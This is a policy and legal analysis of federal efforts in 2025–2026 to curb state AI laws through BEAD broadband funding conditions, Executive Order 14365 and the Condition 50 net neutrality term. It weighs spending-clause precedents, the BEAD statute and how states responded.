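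Bullock and Arnold's interpretation fits the wording best. Cruz was probably right that a state could stay out of the pause by refusing the new money, but wrong to suggest that states that joined would risk only their share of the $500 million. In practice, NTIA could have applied more pressure, because it had not yet approved states' final plans. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NTIA, gave states reason to worry when he wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional programme could do only if every state joined.

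The 27 June rewrite narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. The Center for American Progress found that the new text fixed nearly all the problems the group had identified with the original broadband money, although one ambiguous phrase remained. However, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, still saw a threat to the full $42.45 billion in the 30 June text. Cruz and Cantwell also still disagreed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

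### How the pause would have fared under Dole

A condition that applied only to the new money would probably have satisfied most of the limits in South Dakota v. Dole, the 1987 drinking-age case. Courts rarely question whether spending serves the general welfare, and building AI infrastructure would easily qualify. The condition also would not have induced states to violate anyone's constitutional rights, since states have no general duty to regulate AI.

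The most serious problem would have been the lack of clear notice. State officials needed to know which money they were risking, and even specialists in the programme could not agree on that. They also needed to know which laws they would have to stop enforcing. Judging whether a law places a "disproportionate burden" on AI is at least as hard as judging whether pandemic aid "indirectly" offsets a tax cut, and several appeals courts had found the tax-cut wording too vague.

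The uncertainty about which money was at risk might have helped states in court. Judges could have limited the condition to the $500 million on the ground that Congress had not clearly put the original grants at risk. But such a ruling could have come too late for a state's construction plans. Weiner points out that NTIA's decisions on BEAD are unusually hard to challenge because they are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act and subject to a heightened standard of review.

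The bill had a stronger case on relatedness than a bare condition on broadband grants would have had, because it added AI infrastructure and deployment to the permitted uses of BEAD money. The federal government could argue that it did not want to pay for AI systems in a state whose laws discouraged their use. That is a plausible reason to attach the pause to a new AI fund, but it barely applies to a state that wants its original grant only to lay cable.

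The stricter test in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's Dole dissent might not have helped the states either. She would have allowed conditions that Congress could impose directly under its commerce power, and Congress could probably use that power to displace many state AI laws.

A coercion claim would have depended on which money was at risk. The table uses the same estimates as the earlier comparison of highway penalties. Those estimates imply state revenue of about $3 trillion a year.

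| Condition | Money at risk | Approximate share of one year's state revenue |
|---|---|---:|
| Drinking age of 21 | 8% of highway aid, every year | 0.13% |
| AI pause, new money only | $500 million, once | 0.02% |
| AI pause, all BEAD money | $42.95 billion, once | 1.4% |

Even the largest of these figures is far below the 10% in the Medicaid case. States would have spent BEAD money over several years, and the loss would have averaged about 0.3% of revenue a year if spread over five. But the broad version shared two features that troubled Chief Justice John Roberts in the Medicaid case. It used money for one programme to press states into a separate policy, and it changed the terms after states had joined. A court might have agreed with states on both points and still ruled against them because the sum was too small.

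### Could Congress have enacted the ban without any money?

The House ban had no grant attached, so its validity would have depended on the rule in Murphy v. NCAA, the 2018 sports gambling case, that Congress can preempt state law only by regulating private actors. The ban was addressed only to states, but that wording would not necessarily have made it invalid.

In *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), the Supreme Court majority discussed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which also says that no state may enforce certain laws, namely those on airlines' rates, routes or services. The majority accepted this kind of wording because in effect it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints.

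Opponents of the ban stressed those federal constraints. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argued that the airline law was part of a comprehensive federal scheme, while no federal framework governed AI. The House bill gave companies no express right and imposed no duties on them. If barring states from regulating were enough to create a right, almost any command to a state could count as preemption, and the rule in Murphy would mean little. Goodman also doubted that Congress could override every law the ban covered, such as a Tennessee rule on AI teaching products made by a Tennessee company for Tennessee schools.

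Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, disagreed, though he thought broad preemption without a federal standard would be bad policy. He found no case in which the Supreme Court struck down an express preemption clause because Congress had not regulated the field itself. Congress can create rights without building a regulatory scheme around them, as it did in the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. A ban on enforcing state AI laws could likewise give people a right not to be subject to them.

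Riggs also considered a harder case, a moratorium that blocks only new laws. Suppose California bars students from using AI to write essays, Congress then imposes the moratorium, and Montana later passes an identical law. Students could use AI in Montana but not in California, so the moratorium would not give all Americans a right to do any particular thing. Riggs replied that it would still protect everyone from state AI laws passed after a certain date. The House text avoided this problem because it stopped states from enforcing both old and new laws.

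Riggs has the better argument on this point. The gambling statute in Murphy tried to make states keep restricting private conduct, so it gave private parties no new freedom. The House ban would have freed companies from state restrictions, as the airline law did. But the Court has not ruled on a ban that leaves such a large field with no federal rules, and a careful drafter would have expressly stated companies' right to be free of those restrictions.

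A funding condition avoids much of this dispute because a state can refuse it. Even *Just Security* accepted that Congress could offer states money to follow federal AI goals if the conditions were not coercive. But once a state had accepted the money, the Senate pause might have worked partly like a ban. Bullock and Arnold thought companies could probably have sued to stop a participating state from enforcing its AI laws, because subsection (q) was worded as a direct prohibition and did not make the loss of funds the only remedy. They saw this as another Byrd rule problem. A state's promise can be a term of a grant, but a company's right to sue has little to do with how the government spends its money.

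### Testing the comparison with highway laws

Supporters of the pause could cite the highway laws as a precedent. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Asking a state to suspend laws is no different from asking it to pass them.
2. The pause put a similar share of money at risk.
3. It was as closely linked to broadband as the drinking age was to highways.
4. Congress had similar evidence that the policy would do good.
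5. The pause would have created a national standard, as the drinking-age law did.

If all five are true, Congress's use of highway money is a good argument for the pause. The last two help determine whether the policy was wise, but they are not legal requirements.

In Murphy, the Supreme Court called the distinction between ordering a state to act and ordering it not to act "empty". The same reasoning suggests that Congress may pay a state to suspend laws as well as to pass them. The AI pause and the drinking age condition differ more in practice. South Dakota had to change one number in its law, while a state accepting the AI pause would have had to review every state and local rule that might regulate an automated decision. South Dakota could also have lowered its drinking age again and given up future money. The AI pause was to last for years once a state had accepted funds, and if companies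 could enforce it in court, the state might not have been able to end its obligation by returning the money.

The financial pressure on states depended on whether they risked losing only the $500 million or their whole BEAD allocation. Losing only the $500 million would have been a weaker threat than any of the percentage penalties on highway aid. Losing the whole allocation would have been a much stronger one, at least within the programme. The drinking-age law never withheld more than a tenth of the highway funds it covered, so states could refuse to comply and still build roads, whereas a state that lost all its BEAD money might have had to abandon its plans for universal broadband.

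The pressure would also have varied between states. BEAD favours places that lack networks, which are often rural and poor. West Virginia's allocation was about $1.2 billion, or nearly $700 for each resident, compared with a little over $100 in Texas. MLex reported that Republican state lawmakers from Montana to South Carolina warned that the condition would amount to a ban because their budgets depended heavily on federal money. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, carried a related objection that the pause would endanger broadband in conservative and rural states but fail to restrain California. A large, rich state with many AI laws could most easily do without the money, and it would have had to give up the most to get it.

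The drinking age was directly connected to deaths on the roads that Congress was paying for. The pause on state AI laws was reasonably connected to a new fund for AI infrastructure but only weakly connected to the original broadband grants, so the comparison with the drinking age works only for the new fund.

In 1984 Congress had several studies of states that had raised their drinking ages. Some greatly overstated the benefit, but researchers could compare deaths before and after the change. The case for the AI pause rested largely on predictions about compliance costs, investment and China. Many state AI laws were too new for anyone to measure their effects, so opponents of the pause could not show that the laws worked either. Goodman argued that regulation can speed up the spread of a technology by making people trust it, citing cars and medicines, but for AI this was also a prediction.

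The limited evidence favors a short, narrow pause, if any. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which supporters cited as a model, barred one well-defined kind of law, state taxes on internet transactions, initially for three years. The House AI ban would have barred most state regulation of a whole technology for a decade.

The drinking-age law pressed every state to adopt the same age, but the AI pause would have suspended state laws without setting a rule for companies to follow in their place. It might not even have made state policy uniform. If the condition was as optional as Cruz described, states could have refused the money and kept their own laws. To bring in nearly every state, Congress would have needed to make a much stronger threat, which Cruz denied it was doing.

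Only the claim about suspending laws is well supported, and mainly as a point of law. The highway precedents suggest that Congress could have offered the new $500 million on these terms if it had clearly defined which state laws the pause covered. They give much less support for attaching the terms to the original broadband money or for using the pause to create a single national policy.

### The defence bill

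Cruz promised to bring the proposal back, and House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were seeking support for adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill. Legislators like to attach unrelated proposals to this bill because Congress passes it nearly every year. The bill does not go through reconciliation, so the Byrd rule would not have forced Republicans to tie the ban to a grant, but they would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

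On 18 November Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and urged Congress to put it in the defence bill or pass it separately (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the plan "a poison pill". Civil rights groups, consumer groups and state legislators had already opposed the summer's moratorium, and critics now added that state AI laws had nothing to do with defence. Congress left the ban out of the final bill in December, and Trump turned to an executive order.

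## The 2025 executive order on state AI laws and the unreleased broadband money

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to stop states from regulating AI. The order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to deny states with such laws a share of about $21 billion in unspent BEAD broadband money. A year later, the department had apparently not published the list or the terms, and no state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law. But states without AI laws were also waiting for most of that money.

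### What the order told agencies to do

Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify state laws that conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. According to the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The department could largely decide for itself which other laws were onerous.

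The order criticised one law by name, Colorado's 2024 act against "algorithmic discrimination", and claimed that it might force AI models to produce false results. A draft that leaked in November 2025 had also attacked California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to create safety protocols, but the final version left out that criticism. Bullock thought the change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the department would target SB 53.

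Section 5(a) required NTIA to issue a notice by the same March deadline making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are the money left after paying for the approved plans to build networks.

Section 5(b) required each agency to determine whether it could refuse discretionary grants to states that passed conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the grant. Section 5(a) offered no such agreement for BEAD money and did not explain how a state could get off the list.

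Section 5(b) also applied to laws that the Justice Department was merely challenging in court. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to bring these cases, partly by arguing that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. Bullock expected that argument to fail against the best-known laws, because the Supreme Court held in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023) that state laws are generally valid if they do not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Even a weak lawsuit could put a state's grants at risk until a court dismissed it.

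The order promised to protect state child safety laws from the bill that the White House was to draft for Congress, but not from the lawsuits or the funding restrictions.

### Why the order could not displace state law

An executive order instructs federal officials. It does not bind state legislatures or private companies as a federal statute can, and Bullock pointed out that this one did not preempt any state AI law or purport to. A company that broke Colorado's law could not have cited the order as a defence.

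A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given it that power. The order therefore directed agencies to look for powers they might already have. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI output.

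Bullock doubted that either approach would work. The FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, also concluded that the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed. An FTC policy statement generally cannot preempt anything by itself, and Colorado's law did not appear to require any AI system to produce a false answer.

Bullock considered the funding restrictions the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. A legislature might drop a bill to protect its grants even if the federal government would eventually lose in court. Bullock also read the threat as broader than the one in the final Senate drafts of 2025, because it did not depend on a state accepting new money.

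### How $21 billion came to be left over

Under BEAD's original rules, states could use money left over from building networks for related purposes such as job training, telehealth, cybersecurity and teaching people to use the internet. By early 2025, NTIA had approved many states' plans for such spending. Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada had final approval for their whole programmes and were preparing to build.

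In June 2025 NTIA cancelled those final approvals and made every state choose internet providers again. It removed the Biden administration's preference for fibre-optic cable, along with various labour, climate and pricing requirements, and made it easier for satellite and fixed wireless companies to compete. The agency called these changes the "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms. States had to follow NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) to get their final plans approved.

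The same notice withdrew approval for all non-deployment activities. POTs and PANs' *Status of BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) quotes a passage in which NTIA said it would not reimburse states for new spending on these activities and promised updated guidance "in the future". The agency had therefore lowered the cost of construction and stopped states from spending the savings.

By 9 February 2026, NTIA had approved 50 final plans and estimated the savings at $21 billion (*Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved*, 2026). By September, the approved plans were due to spend about $18.2 billion to connect 3.79 million homes and businesses, or roughly $4,800 each.

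The administration called the unreleased money "savings," but many state officials saw it as theirs because NTIA had already allocated it to them under the formula. In December 2025, 164 state legislators urged the Commerce Department to release each state's full amount, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

### What the BEAD statute allows

The legal dispute is about 47 U.S.C. § 1702, the statute that created BEAD. McGrail (2026) analyzed the statute in detail in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* and concluded that states have the better argument. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and previously advised a deputy commerce secretary.

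Subsection (c) sets the formula for dividing the money among states. Under subsection (e), NTIA must approve a state's proposals before the state can draw on its share. The agency must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the act and complies with subsection (f).

Subsection (f) lists six permitted uses:

- connecting homes and businesses with poor service or none
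- connecting institutions such as schools and libraries
- collecting data, mapping and planning
- installing broadband in apartment buildings
- helping people adopt broadband and afford devices
- any other use that the head of NTIA finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program"

If a state fails to get a required proposal approved or to use its full allocation in time, NTIA must redistribute the unused money to other states under the same formula.

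The administration's theory appears to rest mainly on the approval power. If a state's AI laws reduced demand for the networks BEAD pays for, NTIA might decide that funding projects there was not in the public interest or did not serve the purposes of the act. No court has tested this theory, and the administration has not yet fully explained it.

McGrail's main answer is that NTIA must judge the proposed spending, and a state's AI laws are not part of a spending proposal. The agency could reject a plan because it cost too much, used poor technology or left out places without service. But if two states propose identical classes in basic computer skills, and only one requires AI companies to publish safety plans, it is hard to see why the classes would serve the public interest in only one state.

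The formula is another obstacle. If NTIA could refuse a state's whole share because of an unrelated policy, it could replace Congress's division of the money with its own. Bullock made the same point and found nothing in the statute that appeared to give the government unlimited discretion to withhold BEAD funds. The redistribution rule also suggests that Congress expected a state to lose money if it failed to produce an acceptable plan or did not spend its share on time.

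The administration has a better argument about the last item in subsection (f), because that item depends on what the head of NTIA finds necessary. The agency could probably use it to refuse some telehealth or cybersecurity projects. But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and those all concern getting people connected. The phrase also describes what a state may buy, so it probably doesn't give the agency power over state regulation. And a state could avoid relying on it by proposing one of the uses that Congress named, such as wiring apartment buildings.

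McGrail also argued that the demand theory has no clear limit, since it would apply equally to state restrictions on cryptocurrency. The theory is also weak when applied to non-deployment funds, because states wanted to spend some of this money on devices and training that would encourage more people to use broadband. Withholding it would directly reduce the demand that the administration says it wants to protect.

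If a court still found the BEAD statute ambiguous, McGrail expected three rules of interpretation to favour the states. The first is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". The statute does not mention AI, but courts have applied the doctrine mostly to regulation, so its use against a grant condition is less certain. The other two are the rule of clear notice and a similar rule for federal laws that displace traditional state powers such as consumer protection.

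### Getting a court to rule

Even if states have the better reading of the statute, they might struggle to enforce it. Subsection (o) exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states probably could not use the argument that a decision was arbitrary, which succeeded against the Transportation Department's immigration condition.

Subsection (n) also makes NTIA's decisions under the BEAD section harder to challenge. Challenges go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud, partiality or similar misconduct. The listed grounds do not include an honest misreading of the statute.

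States could reply that a decision beyond NTIA's powers is not made under the BEAD section, so this standard does not apply. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, but in NRC v. Texas the Supreme Court called this kind of review narrow and refused it where another statute already provided a way to challenge the agency. States would therefore have to persuade a judge that a process limited to fraud and misconduct gives them no real chance to raise their claim. McGrail added that reading the statute to bar all such claims would mean Congress had given NTIA great power over AI policy and shielded the agency from the courts.

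Constitutional claims might survive more easily, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking them. McGrail expected the answers to the main constitutional questions to depend on the answers to the statutory ones. A judge who accepted the theory about AI and broadband demand would probably also find the condition related to BEAD. Clear notice would depend on whether the statute plainly authorised NTIA to add AI terms. If it did not, a well-drafted policy notice could not fix the problem.

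Delay could also help the government. Bullock warned that the prospect of waiting years for BEAD money might discourage some states from passing AI laws, even if they would eventually win. States also had no final decision to challenge until NTIA issued its terms.

### How much pressure: the case of West Virginia

West Virginia had one of the largest sums at stake relative to its budget. McGrail put the state's non-deployment money at about 2.8% of a $20.4 billion budget, which comes to roughly $570 million. That is nearly half of the state's BEAD allocation and more than $300 per resident.

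As a share of the state budget, the sum is at least five times what South Dakota risked over its drinking age, but far less than the 10% or more that states risked in the Medicaid case. For West Virginia, 10% would be about $2 billion. BEAD money is also paid only once, and the loss spread over four years would average 0.7% of the budget a year.

McGrail estimated that even the most exposed states would lose only 2% to 3% of a year's spending, and concluded that a coercion claim would probably fail. Bullock, however, thought the condition was arguably coercive.

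Section 5(b) could put more money at risk. Bullock's estimate implies that state and local governments receive more than $250 billion a year in discretionary grants, equal to about 8% of annual state revenue, although some goes to cities and counties. Agencies probably could not lawfully withhold most of this money over AI laws. But if many of them tried at once, the amount at risk would be much closer to that in the Medicaid case. States could also object that the government was threatening several separate grants to change one policy, which troubled Chief Justice Roberts in 2012.

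### Missed deadlines and a new bidding round

The administration missed the March deadline for both the list and the BEAD notice, and the FTC missed its own deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The Commerce Department did not respond when *Axios* asked in April about the delay. The work was difficult to finish in 90 days because the agencies had to invent new policies that could survive in court.

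Members of both parties had been asking about the money since before the order. In a December 2025 letter, Republican senators including Jerry Moran of Kansas and Deb Fischer of Nebraska asked NTIA for a state-by-state account of unspent funds and a timetable for guidance, according to KCLY Radio's *Senators Urge NTIA to Clarify Use of Remaining BEAD Broadband Funds*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later promised not to rescind the funds after pressure from Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. The day before the March deadline, Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, wrote to NTIA that executive orders "do not supersede federal law" and gave the agency no power to impound money Congress had appropriated.

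Arielle Roth, who runs NTIA, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that guidance would come "this summer", as Roll Call reported in *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The notice that followed on 3 September let states use some leftover money for a new round of construction in places that still lacked broadband but had not been eligible the year before. NTIA left all other uses to "subsequent guidance", which would also have to list the states barred because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

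The next day, the agency said this guidance would have to wait until it had a better idea of what the new round would cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported two estimates of the round's size. An NTIA slide deck put the number of new locations at about 477,000. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School thought there could be up to 1 million, at a cost of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. The table shows what each estimate would leave of the $21 billion. The cost in the first row assumes $4,800 per location, the average in the plans already approved.

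| Estimate | New locations | Cost | Money left for other uses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NTIA's slide deck, at the average cost so far | 477,000 | $2.3 billion | $18.7 billion |
| Santorelli, low | up to 1 million | $5.6 billion | $15.4 billion |
| Santorelli, high | up to 1 million | $9.3 billion | $11.7 billion |

The first row may be too low, because the remaining places could be harder to reach and component prices have risen. But NTIA plans to cap each state's spending on the new round using its average cost per location, which should hold the total down. Either way, most of the $21 billion would probably remain subject to the AI condition. The order bars states with listed laws from non-deployment funds only, so they should still be able to join the new construction round.

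On 30 September, Senators Jeanne Shaheen (Democrat, New Hampshire) and Susan Collins (Republican, Maine) led another letter urging the Commerce Department to issue the missing guidance. Senators Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, Angus King of Maine, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Mark Warner of Virginia also signed it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

Neenan (2026) reported in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* that NTIA had planned to send states their lists of new locations at the start of September but sent them on 6 November. NTIA's timetable allows up to 97 days to check the lists, 90 for bidding and 90 for the agency's review. If everyone uses the full time, the round will end in August 2027. NTIA could estimate the cost and issue guidance sooner, but it has set no date.

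The AI condition may be only one cause of the delay. NTIA cited the cost of the new round, and it had frozen non-deployment spending six months before Trump signed the order. But the agency cannot issue the notice the order calls for until the Commerce Department decides which state laws are onerous. That decision would give states something specific to challenge in court, so the administration has some reason to put it off.

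Meanwhile, states face other disputes over BEAD terms. One term, Condition 50, bars states from enforcing net neutrality rules. California said it still wanted to enforce its rules when it accepted its funding in the autumn of 2026, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

### What states did after the order

Six months after Trump signed the order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning not to, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In its review of 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, found expanding state regulation and interest from both parties, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

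California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for developers of the most powerful AI models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California acted before the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the order, knowing that the administration might withhold money. Illinois followed in 2026.

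Colorado, by contrast, replaced its law against algorithmic discrimination with a narrower one, SB 26-189, a few weeks before the original was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* explained that the new version makes existing civil rights laws the standard for judging whether an AI system is biased.

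The order had singled out Colorado's law and may have influenced the change, but the state had plenty of other reasons to make it. Governor Jared Polis had criticised the original law since signing it in 2024, and disliked it enough to support a federal pause on state AI laws. Colorado had also postponed the law's starting date in August 2025, months before the order.

The state also faced a lawsuit from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case and argued that parts of the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment, according to a *Politico* article quoted by Currier (2026). The federal government had never before intervened in a suit against a state AI law. A state already unhappy with a law may well prefer rewriting it to defending it against both a company and the federal government, whatever happens to its broadband money.

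After Colorado narrowed its law, the FTC proposed its overdue policy statement on 1 July, which suggested that federal law might preempt even the new version. The commission took public comments until 31 July, according to News From The States' *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). Colorado therefore could not be sure that its changes would keep it off the Commerce Department's list, whereas a state that raised its drinking age to 21 in the 1980s knew that its highway money was safe.

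### The funding threat and White House lobbying

In early 2026 Utah legislators abandoned a bill on AI transparency after the White House told them it opposed the measure. *Axios* described a wider pattern of White House officials calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the officials disliked. This pressure does not depend on grants. A Republican legislator may not want to disagree publicly with a Republican president, and an official can explain in one call exactly what the White House objects to in a bill.

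The effect of the funding threat is hard to separate from that of these calls because both often reached the same states. Rural Republican states tend to have a lot of BEAD money relative to their budgets, and their legislators are the most likely to listen to the White House. A legislator who drops a bill after a call may be thinking of party loyalty, broadband money or both. Officials can also mention the money during the call, and the threat then makes the lobbying more effective.

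The funding threat also applied to New York and Illinois, whose Democratic leaders had little political reason to please the administration, and both states passed AI laws anyway. This suggests that the threat alone was not enough to stop states that strongly wanted to regulate AI. The two cases are weaker evidence about poorer states, which could not give up BEAD money as easily.

The threat was also vague. For most of 2026, legislators did not know which laws would make a state ineligible, when NTIA would release the money or how states could spend it. In response, some may have written narrower bills or waited a year. Others may have concluded that the administration would never carry out the threat, particularly after it missed its own deadline.

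A better test would compare similar Republican states with large and small amounts of non-deployment money. If the funding threat mattered, the states with more to lose should have dropped or weakened more AI bills. Until someone makes that comparison, the better explanations are White House lobbying in Utah, and the state's own doubts and the lawsuit in Colorado. The funding threat may have contributed in both states.

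### Bills to preempt state laws directly

The order also told White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. Their proposal, produced in March 2026, was a four-page list of priorities that left most of the work to legislators. *Axios* expected House and Senate Republicans to struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that could also attract Democrats.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, later released a more specific draft bill in the House. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks from their models.

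The draft is much narrower than the ban the House passed in 2025. It would probably block California's and New York's laws on advanced models. It probably would not block state rules on how employers, insurers or therapists use AI, although much would depend on how courts read the word "targeting". The draft therefore concentrates on advanced models, where the case for a national rule is strongest.

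It would also be easier to defend in court than the 2025 ban because it would regulate companies directly, which brings it closer to ordinary preemption under Murphy v. NCAA.

A law of this kind would not need a grant condition. It would apply in California and New York whether or not they needed broadband money, and it would not affect West Virginia's funding. But it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. The draft's federal safety duties and three-year limit could help win some of those votes.

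By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the draft or any other broad preemption of state AI laws. Any bill it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

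## The broadband grant term that bars states from enforcing net neutrality

While states waited for the AI terms, NTIA was already using BEAD money to stop them from enforcing net neutrality. Condition 50, which it added to BEAD's grant terms in November 2025, makes each state promise not to apply net neutrality rules or price controls to internet providers that receive BEAD money. A year later, California accepted $1.4 billion in a letter that also disputed the promise.

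Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful websites and apps alike. A provider bound by it may not block or slow them, or charge them for faster delivery.

The federal government repealed its own net neutrality rules in 2017, and California passed a replacement in 2018. Industry groups later argued that federal law preempted California's statute and a New York law capping internet prices for poor households, but they lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2022 and the Second Circuit in 2024. Condition 50 uses a grant to offer many internet providers the relief from state law that the industry sought in those cases.

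### What each state promises

Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, announced the policy in a speech on 28 October 2025, and the wording appeared three weeks later in NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025). A state must commit not to enforce any rule that "directly or indirectly regulates the rates, terms, and conditions of broadband internet service". The commitment also covers "net neutrality rules, open access, or other utility-style rules". Open access rules require network owners to let competitors use their networks.

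NTIA defines a net neutrality rule broadly, to include bans on blocking or slowing traffic and on paid priority, limits on data caps, and any general standard of conduct for internet providers. The definition covers contract requirements as well as laws, so a state could not require net neutrality even from the companies that supply its own offices.

The word "indirectly" makes the promise's limits unclear. NTIA justifies the grant term by citing laws that "specifically target broadband internet service", but the promise is not limited to those laws. A company could argue that a general consumer law against hidden fees indirectly regulates the terms of its service. The word "indirectly" created a similar problem in the 2021 condition on state tax cuts.

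The grant term may also cover some public safety rules. In 2018 Verizon slowed the mobile connection of firefighters helping to fight a huge California wildfire, and the state then banned providers from slowing first responders' service in emergencies (van Schewick, 2026, *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*). That ban fits NTIA's definition, which includes any rule against throttling. Rules that require companies to keep their networks running during disasters are harder to classify.

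The promise protects a funded provider and its affiliates "anywhere it provides service within the State". Under NTIA's *BEAD FAQs v23* (2026), it applies to existing and future laws, and to every location the company serves, whether or not BEAD paid for the connection. Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, lists the largest planned grants in California:

| Provider | Planned grant | Share of the $1.42 billion |
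|---|---:|---:|
| Comcast | $400 million | 28% |
| AT&T | $331 million | 23% |
| Verizon and Frontier | $173 million | 12% |
| Amazon's satellite service | $55 million | 4% |
| SpaceX's Starlink | $22 million | 2% |

By van Schewick's count, the promise would shield three of the state's four major home internet providers and two of its three major wireless carriers. The protection would be statewide regardless of grant size, so Starlink, with a $22 million grant, would get the same protection as Comcast, with $400 million. A competitor with no BEAD grant would still have to obey every state rule.

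A provider keeps this protection while any of its BEAD projects is in its construction period or the "federal interest period" that follows, when the government keeps a claim on property it helped to pay for. Providers have four years to build, and the federal interest then lasts until ten years after the end of the year the project closes. A provider whose project closed in 2030 would keep the protection until 31 December 2040, and NTIA has extended Iowa's whole award to that date. Critics therefore say the promise lasts 14 years, but a delayed project could extend it. Roth had mentioned only the construction period in her speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth*.

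### NTIA's reasons

The BEAD statute lets NTIA issue rules and guidance to ensure that projects proceed in a "timely and effective manner". The agency argues that price controls and net neutrality rules discourage investment and raise costs, which makes expensive rural projects less viable. It extends the promise beyond BEAD locations because costs elsewhere in the state could weaken a company's finances, leading it to default on its BEAD commitments or raise prices for all its customers, including those on BEAD networks.

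This argument is reasonable for price caps, because a rural network has high running costs and few customers, and a cap directly reduces what some of them pay. The effect may still be small, since New York has said that its established providers largely offered plans in line with its price law before it took effect.

The argument about net neutrality is weaker. NTIA cites a study by Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues, which found that net neutrality rules greatly reduced investment in fibre networks across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But BEAD normally pays up to 75% of a project's cost, so its projects depend much less on private investment. Comcast, AT&T and Verizon also sought California grants while the state's net neutrality law was in force, although they knew by the time California submitted its final plan that NTIA meant to shield them from it.

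NTIA also relies on a sentence in the statute that says nothing in it authorises the agency "to regulate the rates charged for broadband service". NTIA concludes that Congress would not have wanted states to do what the agency may not. That doesn't follow, because states do not get their power over prices from NTIA, and Congress could easily have barred them from using it. Opponents could also cite the sentence against NTIA, since making states lift price caps affects what customers pay. Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground* reported the view that courts should laugh NTIA's threat "out of the room".

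### California's decision

The threat affected California well before the state had a final award to sign. Supporters of a bill on broadband prices withdrew it because they had heard it would endanger the state's $1.86 billion BEAD allocation, according to Community Networks.

In December 2025 California asked NTIA to approve $1.58 billion in grants covering 338,564 homes and businesses. In July 2026 NTIA approved a smaller plan of $1.42 billion for 270,571 locations, Fierce Network reported. NTIA issued the award on 31 August. California had until 1 November to accept it, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

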